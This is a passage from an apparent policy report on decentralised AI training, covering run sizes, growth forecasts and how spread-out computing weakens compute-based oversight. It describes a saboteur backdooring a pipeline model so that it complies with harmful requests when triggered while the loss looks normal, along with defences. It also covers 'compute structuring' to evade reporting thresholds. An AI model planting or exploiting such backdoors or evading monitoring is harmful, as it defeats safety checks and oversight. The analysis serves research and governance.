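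In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) tested sabotage in a pipeline. They split a model with 1 billion parameters into four stages and fine-tuned it on financial conversations while a saboteur controlled one middle stage. The saboteur could not see the model's input or output text, yet the finished model complied with 94% of harmful requests that included the backdoor trigger, compared with about 20% for a model fine-tuned without sabotage.

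The loss on held-out text barely changed, so someone watching only the loss would have missed the backdoor. Additional safety training reduced the backdoor's success rate to just over 60%. Ersoy and colleagues left other defenses to future work. They assumed that the saboteur knew the original model and which layers it held, which is realistic when a network fine-tunes a public model.

*SENTINEL* (2026) proposes a defense for pipelines. The defense keeps running averages of the activations and gradients that pass between stages and flags nodes whose messages deviate too far from them. Duplicating every computation would catch more but slows training, and random spot checks can come too late because some attacks do damage within a few steps. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, saboteurs who escape detection have a negligible effect on whether training converges. This proof offers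 little assurance against backdoors, since the backdoored model in the experiment by Ersoy and colleagues still learned its task normally.

The main experiments used models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so they do not show how hard it would be to poison a run like Covenant-72B. They do show that checking participants' work is different from checking the model. Gauntlet can provide evidence that participants did useful work, TOPLOC that they used the right model, and Verde that they followed instructions, but work that passes all three checks can still produce an unsafe model. Even a safety test of the finished model can miss a backdoor if the testers don't know the trigger.

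### The central points that remain

Someone has to run these checks, which in practice leaves a few participants with some control. In Covenant-72B, a validator scored the updates and chose which ones counted. In Gauntlet's first run, several validators set the rewards, but the one with the most tokens staked supplied the checkpoints and the list of peers to include. Lidin and colleagues describe this as a simplification that later versions could remove.

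Lidin and colleagues limited Covenant-72B to 20 contributors per round. About 24 peers were active on average, so spares could replace any that dropped out, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. One company, Cloudflare, stored all the peers' updates, so an outage there could have halted training. The team also adjusted the training schedule during the run. They held the learning rate flat for a while in mid-run because fewer peers had joined than expected, and lowered the outer learning rate when progress stalled near the end.

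Agora has a gatekeeper called the Authorizer, which Pluralis operated while training its 8.6-billion-parameter model. The Authorizer checked each newcomer's identity, hardware and connection, and tried to confirm that the node was running unmodified software. It then assigned the node to a stage. The run had room for about 60 contributors at a time. Of 612 clients that asked to join, counted by internet address, the Authorizer admitted 208. It turned away most requests because the run was full.

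Each admitted node received a signed credential to show other nodes, so the Authorizer did not have to approve every exchange. But the credentials expired quickly, and Pluralis could exclude a node by declining to renew its credential. Pluralis also stored the checkpoints and hosted a monitoring system that compared the nodes in the network with the list of those it had admitted.

Both projects call their training permissionless, which is fair in that nobody had to approve contributors in person. But each had an identifiable team that could change the rules during the run, and a regulator could in principle place duties on such a team. Avraham and colleagues hope Agora will eventually run without a central operator. It would then need another way to keep out malicious nodes and to stop one person from joining under many names.

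## How large are decentralized training runs, and could they catch up with the leading laboratories?

The largest decentralized run with a known amount of training compute is Covenant-72B, at about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The leading laboratories use hundreds of times as much. In December 2025, Epoch AI forecast that decentralized training would keep growing faster than the leading laboratories' training but would not catch up this decade. A year later that conclusion still looks right, although growth has been slower than the forecast assumed and some of the forecast's numbers are inconsistent with each other.

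### The main runs

The table covers pretraining runs that pooled hardware from independent owners. It leaves out companies' own linked data centers and INTELLECT-2, which further trained an existing model. The compute figures come from the formula 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Run and developer | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Participants | Who could join? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
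| INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect | late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | up to 14 nodes | approved contributors |
| Consilience, Nous Research | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | – | approved contributors |
| Covenant-72B, Covenant AI | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | at least 70 in all, about 17 per round | anyone with the hardware |
| Pluralis-8B, Pluralis Research | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 nodes in all, about 60 at once | anyone who passed automatic checks, while places lasted |

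Avraham and colleagues also directly measured the compute used to train Pluralis-8B with Agora. They got 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, about a fifth more than the formula gives.

The size of a training run, measured in compute, depends on the number of tokens processed as well as the number of parameters. Macrocosmos, the developer of the IOTA pipeline system, has trained a model with 100 billion parameters across 16 stages, using single A100 chips in different parts of the world. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, reports about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data-center setup and calls the run the largest pretraining run over the open internet. That claim is consistent with the model's parameter count, but Cruz also describes the run as an early one, and it would have to process about 800 billion tokens to match the compute of Covenant-72B.

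All of these runs are much smaller than a run that one donor can pay for. Open Athena's Marin run used about five times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

### What Covenant-72B achieved

An average round of Covenant-72B used about 135 B200 chips, at eight per participant. Lidin and colleagues give enough detail to work out the network's speed. In each round, a participant took 30 steps on 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 11.8 million tokens. With 16.9 participants contributing on average, the network processed about 200 million tokens per round. At 21 minutes per round, training on 1.1 trillion tokens takes around 81 days, which implies an average speed of about 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

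They compared the finished model with two earlier decentralized models and three trained in ordinary data centers. MMLU consists of exam questions with four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. The last column is the average of all seven tests they used.

| Model | Where trained | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU | HellaSwag | Average |
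|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consilience | internet | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2 | 63.7 | 49.0 |
| INTELLECT-1 | internet | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7 | 70.3 | 57.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | data center | 8.4 × 10^22 | 41.7 | 76.2 | 61.3 |
| K2 (65 billion parameters) | data center | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5 | 82.9 | 69.3 |
| Covenant-72B | internet | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1 | 80.6 | 69.6 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | data center | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6 | 84.3 | 71.3 |

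Covenant-72B did about as well as K2 with 13% less compute, and came within two points of LLaMA-2-70B with little more than half its compute. This is good evidence that training over the internet can produce a competent model of this size. It doesn't show that decentralized training doesn't reduce quality, because the models learned from different data. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, while Covenant-72B trained mostly on a web collection that researchers filtered in 2024. Its training finished with 14 billion tokens of selected text, over a quarter of it instructions and answers. Lidin and colleagues attribute the differences in scores mainly to data and training recipes.

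A training run's total compute can be a poor guide to how well the model performs. Consilience used more than three times the compute of LLaMA-2-7B but scored 12 points lower on average, and its MMLU score is no better than guessing. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes the run as a test of whether the company's network could train at that scale, and says the company would now work on quality.

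The Covenant AI team also turned its model into a chatbot, but did this last stage outside the network. The chatbot followed precise instructions better than the chat versions of K2 and LLaMA-2-70B, scoring 64.7 on a test called IFEval against their 45.5 and 40.7. On school mathematics problems it scored 63.9, well below K2's 79.0, and it came last of the three on a test of multi-step reasoning. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with the model in 2023 or 2024 but that it might seem "a bit old fashioned in 2026".

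### How fast were the connections?

Lidin and colleagues report an average communication time of 70 seconds per round, with connections capped at 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. These figures are inconsistent. A compressed update is about 2 gigabytes, or 16 gigabits, so each node would need about 145 seconds to upload its own update and about 510 seconds to download those of about 16 others.

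| | At the stated speeds, in megabits | If the speeds were in megabytes |
|---|---|---|
| Uploading one update | 143 seconds | 18 seconds |
| Downloading 16 updates | 504 seconds | 63 seconds |
| Reported communication time | 70 seconds | 70 seconds |

At the stated speeds, the upload alone would take twice the reported time. The times roughly agree if the speeds were in megabytes per second, which would make them eight times faster than in megabits, and if some uploading and downloading overlapped. The same paper cites an 8-billion-parameter run with 15 participants, the same stated speeds and 12 seconds of communication. With the same compression, the upload would take 16 seconds if the speeds were in megabits. If they were in megabytes, the upload would take only 2 seconds and the downloads about 6 more. A mix-up of units is therefore the most likely explanation, though the paper doesn't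 confirm it.

The difference affects who can take part. In megabytes, the caps correspond to 4 gigabits per second down and nearly 0.9 up, far beyond most home connections. At the printed speeds, communication would take almost 11 minutes per round, and the chips would compute only about 65% of the time, instead of the reported 94.5%. A machine with eight B200 chips is data-center equipment, and its owner probably has a data-center connection as well, although BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes the participants as anonymous miners on home internet connections.

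### Pluralis-8B and consumer hardware

Pluralis-8B is better evidence of what ordinary graphics cards can do, because Pluralis excluded nearly all data-center chips from contributors' machines. Of the 330 contributor nodes, 55% used one of two gaming cards, the RTX 4090 or 5090, and the rest used professional cards. The median download speed was 703 megabits per second. Over the 40 days, Avraham and colleagues counted 669 arrivals and 607 departures, including repeat visits by the same machines.

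The network processed about 170,000 tokens per second once it had stabilized. To judge its efficiency, Avraham and colleagues divided this by the combined advertised speed of its chips. The result was 63% of what a cluster of H100 chips achieves when it trains a Llama model of similar size. Contributors' chips ran at about 20% of their advertised speed, while those that Pluralis used for the first and last stages reached 36 to 39%. Some of the lost efficiency came from spare capacity that Pluralis had put into the contributors' stages so that the whole pipeline would not slow when contributors left.

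In the last third of the run, many contributors left at the same time and the loss jumped, but it recovered within a few thousand steps. The centralized run used for comparison covered only 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. Pluralis had set the learning-rate schedule for 154,900 steps, but the run stopped at 60,000.

Pluralis itself, rather than outside contributors, supplied a large share of the computing power. It ran 44 of the roughly 100 machines that held part of the model at any one time. Its machines in the first and last stages provided 30% of the total advertised speed. If its machines in the middle stages were as fast as the contributors', Pluralis provided about half of the total. The whole network trained at roughly 9 × 10^15 FLOP/s, an eighth of the speed of the Covenant-72B run.

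### Epoch AI's forecast

Epoch AI estimated that the compute of decentralized runs had increased 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20 times a year. Training compute at the leading companies was growing about 5 times a year. The largest decentralized runs were about a thousand times smaller than leading models such as xAI's Grok 4, but by these rates the gap would shrink by a factor of 20/5, or 4, every year. The time to close it is

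years = log(gap) / log(4)

On this calculation, a 1,000-fold gap would close in 5.0 years, at the end of 2030. Epoch AI's answer of five and a half years corresponds to a gap of about 2,000-fold, which would close in mid-2031. The difference between the two dates matters little because the initial gap is a rough figure.

Epoch AI doubted that the trend would last that long, though not mainly because of slow connections. Starting from INTELLECT-1, it calculated that stronger compression would allow a model eight times as large over the same links. Developers usually increase the training text in proportion to model size, so this would mean 64 times as much compute. Communicating while computation continues could double the model size again, for another factor of four. Together they would raise INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10^22 FLOP to about 1.5 × 10^25.

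Covenant-72B is a partial test of this reasoning. It was 7 times as large as INTELLECT-1, close to what Epoch AI thought compression would allow. But it trained on only 10% more text, so compute rose by a factor of 8 instead of about 50. Fewer participants joined than the team had expected, so computing power seems to have limited this run more than bandwidth did.

To estimate how much hardware a network might attract, Epoch AI looked at two older examples of pooled computing, Folding@home and Bitcoin. Folding@home volunteers use their own computers to simulate how proteins move, and Bitcoin miners own equipment worth about $30 billion. The table adds Covenant-72B's network for comparison.

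| Network | Speed (FLOP/s) | Training compute in about 100 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 7 × 10^16 | 6 × 10^23 |
| As fast as Folding@home at its peak | 2.4 × 10^18 | 2 × 10^25 |
| As expensive as Bitcoin's equipment | 3 × 10^20 | 3 × 10^27 |

The Folding@home figure is similar to Epoch AI's estimates of the training compute of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. The figure is probably too high, because it assumes that volunteers would sustain a peak speed for 100 days. Folding@home also gives each computer a separate task, so its machines don't have to exchange gradients or hold part of a huge model.

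Bitcoin mining machines can't train language models, so the Bitcoin figure compares only spending. Epoch AI estimated that the same $30 billion would buy enough AI hardware for a site of about one gigawatt. The comparison shows that independent owners will invest on this scale when a network reliably pays them. An AI network would need a comparable source of income to attract similar investment.

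From these examples, Epoch AI concluded that decentralized networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold and support training runs 50 to 5,000 times as large, which it expected to allow three to six more years of rapid growth. The arithmetic doesn't support three to six years. At growth of 20 times a year, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. Three to six years would be correct for growth of 4 times a year, but that is the rate at which the gap with the leading laboratories closes.

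Correcting this strengthens the case against catching up. Decentralized runs would reach the Bitcoin-sized limit of 3 × 10^27 FLOP in late 2028. If the leading companies' runs started at 6 × 10^26 FLOP and grew 5 times a year, they would by then be at about 6 × 10^28 FLOP, 20 times larger. To catch up at the end of 2030, decentralized runs would need about 2 × 10^30 FLOP, more than 600 times the limit. Cheaper and faster chips would raise the limit, but probably not by nearly that much in five years.

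Another figure in Epoch AI's forecast, the effective speed of Covenant AI's network, is probably ten times too high. Epoch AI put it at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, about 300 times slower than the largest AI data centers, and said the network would need to grow 30-fold to match Folding@home. At that speed, less than threefold growth would be enough. A speed of 9 × 10^16 FLOP/s would fit the 30-fold figure, and it is close to the 7 × 10^16 implied by the details of the Covenant-72B run. If the network ran at 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s, the largest data centers were about 4,000 times as fast.

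### What has happened since

Growth of 20 times a year would have produced a decentralized run of about 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026. The largest run with a known compute total is still Covenant-72B, which used about a twentieth of that and was already under way when Epoch AI published its forecast. Orion-100B would need to train on close to 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP.

Recent growth has also been slower than the long-term rate. Compute rose eightfold between INTELLECT-1 in December 2024 and Covenant-72B in March 2026, or about fivefold a year, no faster than Epoch AI's figure for the leading companies. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but the 20-fold annual rate also depends on a small number of runs, and the early ones were so small that later runs could easily be many times larger. Even the 600,000-fold increase averages only 14-fold a year if it took a full five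 years.

Several teams behind these runs have changed direction. Nous Research moved from one large run to several smaller ones in parallel, including further training of a 36-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company ByteDance. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 centrally. Covenant AI left the Bittensor blockchain a month after announcing Covenant-72B.

The gap may be smaller than Epoch AI thought. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP, or less than about 210 times the compute of Covenant-72B. Other companies may use more. The compute gap also understates the difference in ability, because the laboratories get more out of each operation with methods they often don't publish.

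The crossing date is very sensitive to all these assumptions:

| Starting gap | Decentralized growth per year | Leading companies' growth per year | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in December 2025 | 20× | 5× | end of 2030 |
| 1,000 in December 2025 | 14× | 5× | autumn 2032 |
| 6,000 in December 2025 | 20× | 5× | spring 2032 |
| 210 in December 2026 | 20× | 5× | late 2030 |
| 210 in December 2026 | 5× | 5× | never |
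| 210 in December 2026 | 5× | none | spring 2030 |

The gap of 6,000 accounts for Epoch AI's rough estimate that a run with 10,000 nodes would need six times the compute for the same quality. Decentralized runs could catch up before 2031 only if they returned to 20-fold growth, which did not occur in 2026, or if the largest training runs stopped growing for a long time. In either case, they would also need a large supply of hardware.

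### Who would supply the hardware, and who would pay?

To complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, a network would need to be about 170 times as fast as the one that trained Covenant-72B. At the same efficiency, it would need around 2,900 participants with eight B200 chips each, or 23,000 chips in total. A network like Pluralis-8B's would need about 130,000 machines with a graphics card. Neither estimate includes the efficiency lost by training with so many copies of the model.

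Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of AI hardware at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, with less than 2% of it in the largest data center. A decentralized network could therefore reach 10^26 FLOP with well under 1% of the stock. But the chips would have to be free for months at a time, and their owners would have to prefer this use to renting them out. Epoch AI thinks a significant fraction of the stock may be idle for long periods but doesn't estimate how much of that idle hardware a network could use.

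The two runs of 2026 give some idea of how many people are willing to join. Covenant-72B did not always fill its 20 places per round. Pluralis-8B was usually full, and admitted contributors typically waited almost six hours for a place. Still, only tens of the 612 clients that asked to join were active on a typical day. Admitting everyone might have doubled or tripled the network, but would not have made it a thousand times larger. Other projects may find more support. BlockEden.xyz reports that Gensyn's marketplace for computing jobs had the equivalent of over 5,000 H100s on its opening day in April 2026. If they all worked on one model at 30% of their advertised speed, they could do about 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, or 27 times the compute of Covenant-72B. But a marketplace divides its machines among many customers' jobs.

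Money is probably a greater obstacle. Covenant-72B took roughly 260,000 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $4 per hour, that is about $1 million, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $220 million. Bittensor pays contributors in its own digital currency, TAO, so their income depends on what investors will pay for it. BlockEden.xyz reports that on April 10, 2026, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced the company's departure from Bittensor, called the network's decentralization "theatre", and sold about $10 million worth of TAO. The price fell by 20 to 28%. Other participants restarted Covenant AI's projects from the published code, so the network survived the loss of its most successful team. But anyone planning a run that lasts months would have to allow for the pay losing a quarter of its value in a day.

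The restarted training project, Teutonic, announced a model with a trillion parameters for May 2026. If such a model used all its parameters for every token and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, training it would take 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Covenant-72B's network would need more than 50 years to do that much computation, and each participant would need about 12 terabytes of memory for a full copy. But the project began with a model of 0.9 billion parameters and a different method. Participants submit competing models, and whoever has the one with the lowest loss gets the entire reward until someone beats it, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic is live*. This lets participants build on one another's models, but it doesn't combine their hardware in a single run. The network later worked on a model of 24 billion parameters, according to TAO Daily's *Teutonic SN3 is cooking a 24B looped transformer*.

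Besides volunteers and cryptocurrency investors, a company or government could sponsor decentralized training by paying thousands of independent computer owners to train a large model. But anyone with $220 million could rent a cluster instead and avoid slow connections, unreliable participants and lost efficiency. For this reason, Epoch AI expects the leading companies to stay with data centers. A wealthy sponsor would have reason to choose a decentralized network mainly if it could not get enough chips in one place or wanted to hide that it had them.

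## Which forms of oversight does spreading out the computing weaken?

Some AI rules apply to every model whose training compute exceeds a certain total. Spreading out the computing does not change that total, so the rules still cover the same models. It can more easily undermine rules and practices that depend on someone noticing signs of the hardware, such as a large building, heavy electricity use or a customer renting thousands of chips. Such rules and practices also matter for the rules about totals, because an overseer who cannot see the hardware has to rely on what developers report.

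### What overseers can measure

| Rule or practice | What it measures | Limit | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | a model's training compute | 10^25 FLOP | in force |
| California's SB 53 | a model's training compute | 10^26 FLOP | in force |
| New York's RAISE Act | a model's training compute | 10^26 FLOP | takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| US executive order 14110 | a model's training compute | 10^26 FLOP | revoked in January 2025 |
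| The same order's rule for clusters | a cluster's speed and network | 10^20 FLOP/s, with links above 100 gigabits per second | revoked in January 2025 |
| Cloud providers' records | chips rented, hours, power, network traffic | – | providers collect them for billing and maintenance |
| Satellite images and power data | a site's size and electricity supply | – | outside analysts use them |

New York amended its frontier AI law in March 2026, and it now closely tracks California's, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The text published by the New York State Senate defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has begun to train one and intends to use that many. A developer can therefore have duties before reaching the threshold. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains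 that the law covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, so a company can't avoid it by training a model elsewhere and offering it in the state.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked, also required companies to report the existence and location of large computing clusters (Heim, Fist and colleagues, *Governing Through the Cloud*, 2024). A cluster exactly at the reporting limit would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed, or in 34 days at 34% of full speed, the efficiency that Heim and colleagues assume for a large run. Slower clusters could reach that total in a few months, and Heim and colleagues acknowledged that the rule would miss some clusters capable of training the most advanced models. The rule also applied only above a minimum network speed, which excluded machines connected by ordinary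 internet lines, whatever their combined computing speed.

Cloud providers know a good deal about their customers without reading their code. Heim and colleagues compare them to banks, which already have to keep records, check identities and stop illegal transfers. A provider can estimate a customer's compute from its bills:

compute = chips × top speed of each chip × time × share of top speed achieved

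Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each can do 10^15 operations a second. At full speed they would do 2.6 × 10^25 operations, well above the EU threshold. At 34% of that speed they would do 8.8 × 10^24, just below it. The bill doesn't show which figure is right, or whether the customer trained one model or ten. Measurements of power draw and network traffic narrow down the possibilities, but providers don't normally look at a customer's code or data.

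Outsiders can learn about large sites without the owner's help. The semiconductor research company SemiAnalysis has mapped Google's campuses around Omaha, Nebraska, showing the distances between them and the power each one adds. It estimated the combined capacity of three of them, about 15 miles apart, at more than 500 megawatts in 2023.

### One company with many sites

Limits on power and cooling are pushing clusters of more than 100,000 chips beyond single data centers, as Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*.

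Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* works out how this could be done for a run that needs 10 gigawatts. The design puts data centers next to 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and connects them with 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The model has 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them active for each token. Training it on 2,000 trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, or 500 times the threshold in California and New York.

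The sites average their gradients after every step, without needing DiLoCo or heavy compression. Training takes about 1.8 million steps in 100 days, or one every 4.8 seconds. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradient is about 1.15 × 10^15 bits. The planned links carry 6 × 10^15 bits per second. Sending the gradient therefore takes 0.19 seconds, and the signal's travel time adds 0.02 seconds. Even if the chips sat idle during each exchange, the run would take less than 5% longer. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, under 1% of the roughly $90 billion needed to build the data centers.

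Nvidia's *Turbocharge LLM Training Across Long-Haul Data Center Networks* describes a smaller test that supports the idea. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 chips, first all in Chicago and then split evenly between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometers away. The chips in each city combined their gradients locally before sending anything over the long link. With two sites, training ran at more than 96% of its single-site speed. Two sites are much easier to coordinate than 23, but the test shows that distance alone slows training only slightly when the connection is good.

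None of this would hide a run. The smallest site in Epoch AI's design has 300 megawatts of power and would alone do about 1.5 × 10^27 operations in 100 days, 15 times the California threshold. The fiber connections would also leave records. New cables along highways need permits from several states. Kryś and colleagues point out that companies could instead use the large amounts of idle cable already in the ground, but the companies would still need contracts with its owners.

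Spreading out the computing makes it harder to tell which sites are working together. Suppose a company trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, split equally among data centers in three countries. Each country's inspectors could find the local data center and estimate that it did 5 × 10^25 operations, but they couldn't tell from this that the model had passed a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The threshold still applies, because the company knows the total and has to report it where the law requires, but inspectors would need records from all three countries to check the report.

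Governments have struggled to obtain such records before. Heim and colleagues note that the United States passed the CLOUD Act in 2018 after American investigators had trouble getting data that American companies stored abroad. The European Court of Justice struck down two successive agreements on transferring personal data from Europe to the United States. A cloud company with data centers in many countries can also face contradictory demands from its home government and the local one.

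Many leading developers run their own data centers, which removes the cloud provider as an independent check. Heim and colleagues warn that a developer and a provider with shared interests have strong incentives to report falsely. But that problem is just as serious at a single site. Extra sites mostly add paperwork and diplomacy. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get enough power, because links between sites can fail and each location has its own permits and regulations.

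### Open networks of volunteers

The organizers of an open network have to tell strangers how to join, so its existence is easy to discover. The training runs so far have also been far too small to reach the compute thresholds.

| Training run | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with the EU threshold | Compared with California's and New York's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B (volunteers and Pluralis) | 2.6 × 10^22 | 0.3% | 0.03% |
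| Covenant-72B (volunteers) | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5% | 0.5% |
| Marin (one project, one cloud company) | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% | 2.5% |
| Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design (one company) | 5 × 10^28 | 5,000 times | 500 times |

Covenant-72B was exempt because its training used too little compute, and a data-center run with the same compute would have been exempt too. If a volunteer network exceeded 10^26 FLOP, the rules based on total training compute would cover its model, though it might be unclear who had to comply.

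Monitoring hardware would work much less well. A participant with eight chips does not stand out in satellite images or power statistics. Participants who own their machines have no cloud provider, and those who rent them look like ordinary small customers. A rule like the one in Executive Order 14110 would not count the network as a cluster, because the connections between its machines are too slow.

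An overseer would depend mostly on the network's own records. In some ways these can be better than what outsiders know about a private laboratory. For example, Bittensor pays its participants through a public ledger, and Pluralis kept a list of every node it admitted. But the records may not show how much compute a run used. The figure for the first Gauntlet run was uncertain by a factor of two, which could leave it unclear whether a model had crossed a compute threshold.

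Spreading out the computing also weakens enforcement. A cloud provider can stop a customer's run by cutting off access, but cutting off one volunteer has little effect because these networks are built to keep going when machines leave. Kryś and colleagues fear that a true peer-to-peer network could train or run a model with no obvious point at which anyone could intervene. They add that developers of decentralized AI recognize this "no off-switch" problem but have no clear solution. The largest networks of 2026 still relied on central teams and shared storage, which gave authorities obvious places to intervene.

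### Splitting a run so that nobody sees the whole

In banking, "structuring" means splitting a large sum into deposits small enough to escape a reporting rule. In compute structuring, a developer similarly divides a training run among several cloud providers, or among small sites of its own, so that no part attracts attention. This becomes more practical when machines can synchronize less often, and Kryś and colleagues consider it one of the main risks of the new training techniques.

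Dividing a training run among several cloud providers could weaken oversight because each provider knows how many chips a customer rents from it, for how long, and how much data goes in and out, but not what the customer rents elsewhere. Heim and colleagues consider it fairly easy to spot a run divided among one provider's data centers, since a single company holds all the records. With several providers, someone has to combine the records. Competitors are reluctant to share them because they contain commercial secrets, and antitrust law may also restrict sharing. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that work on checking customers' identities and monitoring workloads was moving too slowly to deal with the risk.

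Rahman's *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) warns that developers could use dispersed hardware that escapes registration and monitoring requirements to train at the scale of leading models.

Structuring does not change the total amount of computing, so a developer that conceals the total still breaks any law that requires reporting it. Structuring does lower the chance of getting caught, and the developer has to weigh that benefit against the trouble involved.

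Heim and colleagues argue that it would be very difficult for a developer to evade a compute threshold by splitting a training run among providers. A new generation of models has usually needed about ten times as much compute as the last. If regulators set the threshold slightly above current models, the next generation will exceed it about tenfold, and a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each share below it. Few providers have that much capacity to offer, and approaching so many without arousing suspicion would be even harder. This argument depends on the tenfold jump. If a model only slightly above the threshold were dangerous, the developer would need far fewer providers.

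Cost is another obstacle, though a much larger one at the American thresholds than at the European one. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10^26 operations take around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, and renting enough hardware for such a run would cost roughly $220 million. A run at the EU's threshold would cost about $22 million, which many more organizations could pay.

Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* (2025) reports similar doubts from Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, another compute policy researcher. They say that only about a dozen companies own enough data centers to train a leading model, even across several locations, and that a government could track their chip purchases. Anyone trying to build such capacity in secret would need scarce chips, suitable sites, and large construction projects to connect the sites.

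These are good reasons to think hidden training runs at the largest scale are unlikely today, but some will weaken over time. Fiber construction is a useful clue only while training needs fast connections, and low-communication methods reduce that need. Reinforcement learning reduces it further, as Transformer acknowledges, and may become a larger part of training, although Epoch AI's Ege Erdil stresses in the same article that this is uncertain. Chip purchases also become a weaker clue as the world's stock of AI hardware grows. Because 60,000 chips are only about 0.4% of that stock, they would not stand out in sales totals, so a government would have to know who holds them.

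Staffing is probably a weaker obstacle to a secret run than hardware. Ten people managed the Marin run, which used about a fortieth of the compute in question and a single supplier. A secret run on scattered hardware would need more people, and each additional employee or supplier might reveal it.

A developer also needs a motive. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York has cut its maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, less than half a percent of the estimated cost of a run at the threshold. So small a fine would hardly deter a determined developer, but the law mainly requires developers to publish and follow safety protocols, which is probably cheaper than scattering a training run across a dozen suppliers. Structuring would make more sense under a stricter law, such as a ban on large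 runs or a license requirement, or for a group that could not legally buy the compute. Kryś and colleagues are uncertain how likely anyone is to attempt it.

Export controls, which limit who can buy advanced chips, are less affected. Kryś and colleagues expect them to remain relevant because low-communication training needs at least as much compute, but they think some of the fast connections between machines could matter much less.

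### Better algorithms also erode the thresholds

A compute threshold works only if models with worrying abilities need that much compute. Better algorithms reduce the amount needed, whether training happens in one place or many. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the 2026 Claude models stayed below 10^26 FLOP. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that this figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. Some of these models were among the most capable of the year, yet they fell below California's threshold even though nobody had split up the training to avoid it.

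Another forum user, Vladimir_Nesov, replied that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP. Under New York's definition, a single model above that threshold makes its developer a frontier developer, but a company that kept all its models below it would not be one, however capable they were.

Nesov guesses that new methods in 2026 made training about three times as efficient. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^26 after one year and 10^25 after about three. A fixed compute threshold would then cover only increasingly capable models.

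Networks that train many copies of a model need more total compute to reach the same quality. A decentralized model would therefore cross a threshold on training compute at a lower level of ability than one trained in a data center.

Algorithmic progress and decentralization, though, reinforce each other in making monitoring harder. A threefold gain in efficiency would cut the 60,000 chips in Heim and colleagues' example to 20,000 for a model of the same ability, making the run cheaper, easier to divide and less visible. BackslashN sees this as very bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. One such proposal, Plan A, would make advances in algorithms public on the assumption that overseers were watching every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. That assumption fails if much smaller clusters are enough. Another user in the discussion concludes that secret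 projects would be easier than Plan A assumed, so a pause in AI development could not last as long.

Nesov points out that the severity of the problem depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require, which nobody in the discussion knows. Small projects may also benefit less than large ones from new algorithms. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements do little at small scale and more as compute grows. In his hypothetical example, using a mixture of experts makes a run of 10^20 FLOP 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. A volunteer network that copied a leading laboratory's methods might therefore get only part of the gain.

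So far, better algorithms have weakened the legal thresholds more than decentralized training has. In 2026 they brought some leading models below 10^26 FLOP, while the largest volunteer run with a known total reached half a percent of that figure. Leading developers have begun to discuss limits that don't count operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responds to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to base such limits partly on pretraining loss. Loss would reflect improvements in pretraining algorithms, which a count of operations misses, but not what a model learns afterward through reinforcement learning.

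## Who is legally responsible for a model trained by many parties?

Laws on advanced AI put duties on a "provider" or "developer". These terms fit an ordinary laboratory, where one company chooses the data, trains the model, tests it and sells access to it. A decentralized run can divide this work among many parties:

| Role | What they control | What they know |
|---|---|---|
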